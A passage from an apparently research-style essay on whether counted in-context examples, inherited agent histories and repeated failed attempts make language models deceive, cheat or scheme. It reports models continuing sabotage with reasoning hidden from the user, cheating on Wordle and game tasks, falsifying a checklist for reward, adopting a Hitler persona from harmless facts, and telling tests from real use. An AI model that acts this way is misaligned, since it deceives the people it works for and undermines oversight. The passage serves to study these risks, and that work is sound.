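| 128 | None | No | 27% | 27% |
| 128 | High | No | 73% | 30% |
| 0 | None | Yes | 1% | 1% |
| 0 | High | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| 128 | None | Yes | 27% | 1% |
| 128 | High | Yes | 73% | 5% |

The accounts predict the same results in every cell without examples and in the standard many-shot condition, which has 128 examples, no stakes and no statement of the task, so the usual experiment can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ most when the prompt states the task. The statement should remove the examples' effect if the examples change the task, but it should change nothing if they add pressure, because the task was already clear without it.

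The fourth row is weaker evidence because its 30% figure depends on the assumption that a model imitating a deceptive assistant ignores the stakes. If the imitated character also responds to threats, the rate would be higher and the two predictions would be closer.

A fuller version would use counts of 0, 8, 32 and 128, which makes 16 cells. With 256 replies per cell, the experiment would need about 4,100 replies and could easily distinguish 27% from 1%. Every prompt should have the same total length, and prompts without a task statement should contain neutral text in its place.

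Researchers should also run a separate copy of each prompt, replacing the final question with a multiple-choice one about what the model is supposed to do, and record the probability of each option. This is a placebo test in the sense of Dafoe and colleagues. If the pressure account is right, the probabilities should be the same in every cell. If the task-inference account is right, they should shift toward the option of imitating the earlier assistant as the number of examples rises, but only where the prompt doesn't state the task.

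A model's report of how it understood a prompt may be constructed in response to the question, not a record of that understanding. In another of his experiments, Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only that they had done so. When asked later which option they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had the same text up to that question, so no particular choice could have existed earlier. When the prompt specified the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Comparing reports between example counts is therefore safer than trusting any single report. The question has to stay out of the prompts that measure behavior, because it could change how the model reads them.

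Stating the task may not completely fix the model's understanding. In the survey experiments, adding details about the country corrected beliefs about those details and closely related ones but left other beliefs unbalanced. Adding a detail can even increase the imbalance. If readers learn that the country is in the Middle East, they may infer more about its religion from the word "democracy" than they would have before. Likewise, an explicit task statement could seem implausible when 128 exchanges contradict it, and the model might treat the statement as part of a test.

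Dafoe and colleagues had more success with a chance event inside the story. In one version, an assassin shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The army takes over if the president dies, but the country remains a democracy otherwise. Because luck decides the outcome, readers have less reason to revise their other beliefs about the country. A many-shot prompt could similarly include a note that a program picked a random number of exchanges from a file and inserted them before the question. The count would then carry no information about what the user wants. However, when the researchers assigned places by lottery in a survey about subsidized childcare, some imbalance remained, possibly because winners assumed a larger number of places than losers did.

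The result may well fall between the two columns. Suppose that, without stakes, 128 examples add 4 to the log-odds when the prompt doesn't state the task and 1 when it does. The statement would have removed three-quarters of the effect. The rest could be pressure, or it could remain because the model only partly accepted the statement. If the model's reports about its task still varied with the number of examples when the prompt stated the task, the statement had not worked as intended, and the remaining effect would not yet be evidence of pressure.

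## Deception and strategic behavior under a counted dose

Suppose someone ran the trading experiment, and a model shown 128 concealed trades then concealed its own. Most people would call that deception. The word covers at least four different outcomes, and there is much better evidence that examples cause some of them than others.

A model that works for a used-car dealer might write a misleading advertisement because a salesperson asked for one, or answer "yes" when asked whether misleading customers is acceptable. It might hide a car's accident history because every earlier reply in its prompt hid one, or because it has a sales target and has worked out that honesty would lose the sale.

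| Outcome | What the deception is for | Does the rate rise as examples are added? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a user deceive others | The user's purposes | Yes |
| Endorsing a manipulative statement | Nothing, since nobody is deceived | Yes, to nearly 100% |
| Copying a deceptive act | Possibly nothing | Probably, but most experiments count mistakes or other bad answers |
| Deceiving to reach a goal | The model's goal, whether assigned or its own | Not shown with examples, though counted failures come close |

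In the 2024 experiment, Claude 2.0's rate on deceptive requests reached 73%. This rate measures how often the model helps a user who wants to mislead people outside the conversation, while being open with that user.

### Agreement with manipulative statements

Besides psychopathy, Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 on yes/no questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism, acquiring resources, and whether the ends justify the means, using 2,000 questions per trait. With more than 128 examples, the model gave the unwanted answer close to 100% of the time on all four.

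The test involves no strategy, although the names of these traits suggest a strategic agent. The model has nobody to manipulate, and it gains no resources by answering "yes" to a question about acquiring them. The examples also come from the same set as the final question, so the model only has to detect which answer is more common in them. The curves that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to Machiavellianism also fit moral nihilism, which has no strategic content.

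A manipulative agent would also have a good reason to answer "no", since someone who plans to cheat a business partner doesn't usually announce that cheating is fine. A model that admits to Machiavellian views in 128 consecutive answers and then in one more is behaving like an imitator, and its admissions are slight evidence against the idea that it is hiding its aims.

A model's agreement with Machiavellian statements would matter more if it predicted how the model acts. To test this, a researcher could place 128 Machiavellian answers before the trading scenario and check whether the model conceals more trades than it does after 128 answers that express an unrelated trait. There is little reason to assume it would, because models that misbehave in one setting often don't in a similar one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat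 in text-based games and tested 12 models. GPT-5.4-mini exploited a bug in the game's code in 40% of runs but never read its opponent's secret instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug in 8% of runs and read the instructions in 34%.

### Narrow bad examples and unrelated questions

Other researchers have tested whether bad behavior on one subject spreads to others. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the resulting model argued that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The effect did not appear when the training data included a harmless motive for the same code, such as a class on computer security.

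Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In the slides for a conference talk on the work, Betley and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect with examples in a prompt.

Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, did reproduce emergent misalignment with in-context examples. They gave models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families examples of bad behavior in a narrow domain, then asked them harmless questions on unrelated subjects. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the domain of the examples. Some answers were misaligned after only two examples. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent misalignment.

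The published figures differ from those in the 2025 preprint, which gave rates of 2% to 17% with 64 examples and up to 58% with 256. The two versions can't be combined into one dose-response curve, because something other than the number of examples must differ between them: the highest published rate at 16 examples is above the preprint's highest rate at 64. Within the preprint, the highest rate rose with the number of examples, but the ranges cover several models and domains, so they don't show how much the rate changed for any one of them.

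The conflict with the null result may be smaller than it looks. At a true rate of 1%, a researcher needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned reply, so a modest test could easily miss the weakest effects that Afonin and colleagues found. The kind of example may matter too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted fine-tuning data between code and ordinary advice while keeping the content the same. The converted data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. This shows that presentation can greatly affect misalignment, and because the conversions went in both directions, the drop doesn't simply mean that code is a weaker format. These results come from fine-tuning and may not hold for prompts.

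Afonin and colleagues explain their result as a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow the context. In line with this, telling a model to put safety first lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and telling it to put the context first raised the rate. Telling a model to follow the context is close to telling it that its task is to continue the transcript, so the second result fits the task-inference account well. The safety instruction is harder to interpret because, like the warning in the 2024 experiment, it also gives the model a reason to refuse.

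Misaligned answers of this kind need not be deceptive. A model that tells a user that AI should rule over people is openly stating a hostile view. The experiment shows that narrow examples can change behavior on other subjects, an effect that copying their literal content would not produce. To show that the examples make a model deceive, researchers would have to separately score answers meant to create a false belief.

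### Harmless facts and a harmful persona

Examples can cause misaligned answers without showing any bad behavior. In a 2026 forum post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe prompts made of short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favorite music, written in the first person and without his name. Each fact is harmless and could apply to many people. The researchers varied the number of facts, then asked the model five questions about its identity, such as its name, and five open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question 20 times at every count.

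Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler about half the time after six facts and almost always by 15. The curve was S-shaped, and the formula from Bigelow and colleagues fitted it well. As Llama identified as Hitler more often, its answers to the open questions got worse. Its alignment score started at about 92 out of 100. The post gives two figures for the score after the fall, one of about 53 and another of between 20 and 30 after 32 facts. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its score fell only to between 70 and 80.

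Like the insult test, this experiment is hard to describe as pressure, and its examples don't even contain bad conduct that could serve as a precedent. But they suggest who is speaking, and the model answers accordingly.

Some of the open questions, however, encourage answers in character, including one about which historical figures to invite to a dinner party. On a broader set of 38 questions, Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74. The 100 answers at each count also came from five questions repeated 20 times, so they are weaker evidence about questions in general than answers to 100 different questions would be.

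The method failed with three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds. Up to 90 examples from these sets produced essentially no change of persona, although fine-tuning on such data had changed models' behavior in earlier work. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts have to point to a coherent character that is common in the pretraining text. If so, adding examples does not change the persona when the facts don't point to such a character, which would explain why 90 facts about birds have less effect than six about Hitler.

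Even for well-known characters, the effect of one fact depends on the model. GPT-4.1 was more resistant than Llama to the Hitler persona but much more susceptible to the Terminator persona. For the Terminator, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time after a single fact, while Llama reached about 30% after 32 facts.

Berczi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and in-context examples seem to change the same underlying belief about persona. Results from Li and colleagues make this less certain. Their fine-tuned models were most misaligned on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and misalignment averaged −0.73. When they prompted a model to take on an evil persona, this distance made no difference.

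This suggests a test for misalignment caused by examples. If the model gives bad answers mostly to questions similar to the examples, it is generalizing locally from them. If bad answers are equally common no matter how similar the question is, the model has probably adopted a persona that it applies to everything. Measuring similarity requires access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders could run the test on open models such as Qwen but not on closed ones such as Gemini.

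### Earlier misconduct in an agent's own transcript

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or a trading account. Its prompt contains a record of what it has done so far. If that record includes deception, each deceptive step could act as an example for the next one, even without an attacker.

Few published experiments vary the number of earlier deceptive steps and measure what the model does next. Researchers have done this more often with mistakes. *Pigeonholing* puts wrong answers into a model's earlier turns.

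*Pigeonholing* (2026) used 2, 5 or 10 such turns, and every model in that comparison became more susceptible as the number of turns grew. The wrong answers were chosen at random from the multiple-choice options, so the models were not simply repeating errors they already tended to make. The models also became more confident after seeing these answers.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) comes closer to the controls that a study of deception would need. It varies the share of earlier turns that contain errors and measures accuracy at turn 100, so the dose changes while the number of turns stays fixed. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, including in larger models.

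Some kinds of bad behavior carry over from one turn to the next more than others. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question the same and changed what the model had done just before. Refusals and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, tended to recur, while hallucinations recurred much less. A dose-response curve for mistakes therefore can't be used to predict deception.

Roth and colleagues studied repeated cheating directly. Three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. The answer was hidden in a file that the models could find, though they often needed several games to discover the file. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again, a pattern the researchers call addictive.

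They compare games with and without an earlier cheat, which doesn't show what a second or third cheat adds. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having cheated, because after a cheat the context contains the file's location and evidence that reading it works. Some runs may be more prone to cheating from the start, perhaps because the model explored the files early. Suppose half of the runs have an 80% chance of cheating in each game and the other half have a 2% chance. The model would then cheat in 41% of second games overall but in 78% of those that followed a cheat, even if cheating had no effect on later behavior. A cleaner experiment would give every model the file's location and insert a random number of earlier cheats.

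In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave newer models a history of another model's conduct. In their stock-trading simulation, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had strayed from its assigned goal. Several models that had kept to the goal when working alone now continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. In one version, GPT-4o-mini spent 16 or 32 steps minimizing emissions and then 10 more after the goal had switched to profit. The newer models drifted more after the longer history, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered.

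The longer history also left the models with a different portfolio, which could explain the apparent dose effect. Most models recognized the new goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they failed to sell the old ones. Drift here is the share of the budget in the wrong stocks. If an agent buys one unit per step and never sells, 16 wrong steps followed by 10 right ones leave 62% of its portfolio in the wrong stocks, while 32 wrong steps followed by the same 10 leave 76%, so the score rises even though the agent does the same thing at each step.

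An agent's earlier error changes both its record and its environment. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates these two effects. Removing the error from the record alone hurts the agent if the environment still contains it.

An agent that has falsified three reports can have a motive to falsify a fourth, because an honest one might expose the others. Each lie then gives the agent both an example to imitate and a reason to keep lying, so the number of lies would measure the two effects together. Researchers could separate them by placing the earlier lies in finished, unrelated tasks, so that an honest report would not expose those lies.

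*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides the most direct evidence on deceptive histories. It covers four Claude models from 2026 in 297 scenarios, where each model works as a research agent inside an AI company. None of them sabotaged the research unprompted. In a second test, the models took over a task in which another model had already begun a sabotage attempt, and they could see that model's reasoning and actions in the record. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

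When Mythos Preview continued sabotage from a history that included reasoning about it, its reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65% of cases. It would reason about sabotage while describing the work as benign. The figure was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Misleading the person it is working for is much closer to real deception than agreeing with a statement is. But the plan was already in the history, so we can't tell from this test whether the model was pursuing sabotage as a goal or completing a story about a saboteur.

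UK AISI cut the histories at various points before handing them over, so the number of sabotage steps in each history can serve as the dose. Reporting the continuation rate by that number would give the dose-response curve missing from this literature. Length alone seems to be a poor substitute. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested nine models on 477 tasks with added pressure, longer runs did not consistently contain more deception. The deceptive cases were concentrated in tasks where someone in authority gave a directive or where a tool or file was corrupted.

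### Counting failed attempts

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a counted dose of strategic deception, although it contains no examples of deception. The experiment gave four OpenAI models tasks that they could score well on only by cheating. In one task, the model has to edit a checklist to make a user believe it has done research that it hasn't. After each low-scoring attempt, the model receives its reward, writes a reflection on how to do better and tries again, with all its earlier attempts still in the prompt.

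The share of runs with successful cheating rose from almost zero on the first attempt to as much as 97%, depending on the model. More capable models cheated more often and after fewer attempts.

A cumulative share like this can't fall as attempts are added, because each attempt gives the model another chance to cheat, just as repeating a harmful request gives it another chance to comply. But extra chances can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, which never cheated in 10,000 separate single attempts but did so in 2% of the runs with reflection. Its true rate on a single attempt is probably below 0.03%, and at that rate it would take nearly 70 independent attempts to reach 2%. The runs on the full set of tasks had only five or ten attempts, so the contents of the prompt must have made cheating more likely.

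This dose differs from a set of harmful examples in a way that matters for strategy. The earlier attempts show the model what failed, and it has to find the deceptive method itself. In one transcript, a model first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete. After it reflected on its low reward, it planned to deceive the user and then claimed that everything was done. (The researchers had previously fine-tuned this model on two easier cheating tasks, so it was not an ordinary assistant.)

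Like the failed trades proposed for the trading scenario, these failures are a more natural dose of pressure than examples, but each one also gives the model information about the task. A low reward for an honest report suggests that the task's designers want something else, so a model might conclude that editing the checklist is the intended solution. McKee-Reid and colleagues note that the model's reasoning was often less coherently deceptive than in their clearest transcripts. Sometimes the model tried to finish the remaining work, even though it had read in the prompt that it was too late.

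The number of attempts is not randomly assigned, either. A run ends when the model succeeds, so only runs in which the model has not yet cheated reach a fifth attempt. Researchers could measure the effect of each failure by preparing histories with 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 failed honest attempts and letting the model make one new attempt after each history.

### What a rising curve would imply about scheming

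Suppose an agent's deception rate rose from 1% to 60% as researchers added deceptive steps to its history. A scheming model, one covertly pursuing its own goal, might produce that result, but so would a model that continues whatever pattern is in its prompt. The experiments with mistakes show that such models exist, because models in them make more errors after seeing errors, without any hidden goal of being wrong.

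Even deception that appears only in certain conditions need not involve a goal. Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler with an equal number of ordinary AI answers and put tags around the Hitler facts. Llama then took on Hitler's persona when the final question was tagged and behaved more like a normal assistant otherwise. When the researchers tagged the ordinary answers instead, the pattern reversed. Llama had learned the condition from the format of its prompt, although a model that behaves well until a signal appears looks like an agent waiting for an opportunity.

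To find evidence of a goal, researchers would have to design a case where copying and strategy lead to different actions. Suppose every example shows a trader hiding an inside tip from a manager by crediting public analysis. In the final case, the manager has already proved that no such analysis existed, but she would believe that a colleague suggested the trade. A model that copies will still credit public analysis, while a model trying to avoid discovery will blame the colleague, a lie that appears nowhere in its prompt. The researchers could also make honesty the more profitable choice and check whether the lying stops.

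If adding examples increased these new, well-chosen lies, that would be evidence that examples can induce goal-directed deception, but it wouldn't show where the goal came from. The examples may have led the model to play a character who wants to avoid discovery, and that goal could disappear when the prompt is removed. A lasting goal should appear across prompts that don't supply it. The sabotage tests without a compromised history check for such a goal, and the four Claude models showed no sign of one.

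A rising curve matters for safety even when no model is scheming, because a model that works on a task with others may inherit a record that one of them has corrupted and continue the sabotage. UK AISI also suggests that models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in untested situations, but says the relationship is unclear.

A flat curve would not rule out scheming. A model with a hidden goal doesn't need examples to deceive and might ignore them, especially if it suspects a test. All the models in the sabotage study could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, and a history with dozens of staged lies would probably be easier to recognize as a test than most scenarios.
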